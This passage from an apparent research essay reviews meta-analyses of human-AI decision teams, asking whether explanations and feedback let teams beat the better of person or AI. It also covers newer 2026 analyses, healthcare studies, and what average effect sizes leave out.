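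More fundamentally, the 0.30 doesn't show that explanations work when people get feedback, because it compares teams with their better member alone, not with teams that had feedback but no explanation. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, teams with explanations beat both partners, which counts in favour of combining feedback with explanations. But the explanations added nothing, since teams that saw only the AI's answer and confidence score did just as well.

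Alufaisan and colleagues (2021), another of the five papers, also gave people feedback, and its results were even less favourable. Of the experiments in the 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, it showed the most harm from explanations compared with the AI's prediction alone. This paper and the previous one directly tested what explanations added when people had feedback, and neither found the benefit that the pooled estimate suggests.

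We can assess whether explanations help people who have feedback by comparing the two figures in the bottom row of the table, 0.30 and −0.02. Their intervals overlap for about two thirds of their length. The paper tests the effect of feedback within each column, but not the difference between these two figures.

Berger and colleagues showed that the averages mostly describe people who had just started using an AI and never learned whether its advice was right, and that under those conditions, teams with explanations clearly did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Feedback would plausibly help, since the assembly-line workers described earlier gradually learned when to overrule their AI, but the pooled data don't establish this.

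Berger and colleagues also examined three studies with case-by-case results. Participants learned to side with a more accurate AI if they had informative signals to learn from. They may have learned only that the AI was good overall, not how to identify its mistakes. In their speed-dating experiment, Ahn and colleagues did vary both explanation and feedback, and found modest effects on performance.

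A decisive experiment would randomly assign people to the four combinations in the table and record s and t as well as accuracy. It need not be large. If explanations and feedback reinforce each other as strongly as the table suggests, about 130 people in each group, or 520 in total, would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect (calculated here). Bansal and colleagues recruited three times that total.

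### Newer systems

Vaccaro and colleagues' search ended in June 2023, so few of the systems they covered resemble a current chatbot. The same group's follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), uses an automated method that can keep adding new studies. Teams again did better than people alone, with g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) across 1,955 effect sizes, but worse than their better member, with g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18).

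The second figure is lower than the 2024 figure of −0.23, but the intervals overlap too much to conclude that teams have become worse. If they have, better AI might be the reason, because people would more often be working with AI that outperforms them.

Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI working alone, so the other 91% can't show whether the team did better than the AI would have by itself.

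Research in medicine has the same gap. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, counted 87 studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and 76 reported positive results. These studies show augmentation at most, and the count doesn't measure how large the benefits were. The review found that explanations and displays of uncertainty had mixed effects. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of human-AI teams in healthcare and found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

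### What an average leaves out

Complementarity can be common even when the average effect is negative. In the preprint's supplement, Berger and colleagues estimate that the true effects behind Vaccaro and colleagues' data have a standard deviation of about 1.1, several times the size of the average. If the effects are roughly normally distributed around −0.23, about two in five are positive (calculated here). A hospital trying to predict how well its own team will do learns more from the accuracy of its clinicians and its AI than from the overall average.

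Most studies also report one average score for the whole session, so a team that starts badly and improves can get the same score as one that never changes. A session of 30 cases can't show what happens after months of use.

Finally, overall accuracy counts every error equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that keeping people involved may make sense even when the AI is more accurate on average, if they prevent rare but serious mistakes. A doctor who overruled the unrepaired pneumonia model only for patients with asthma could save lives while barely changing average accuracy.
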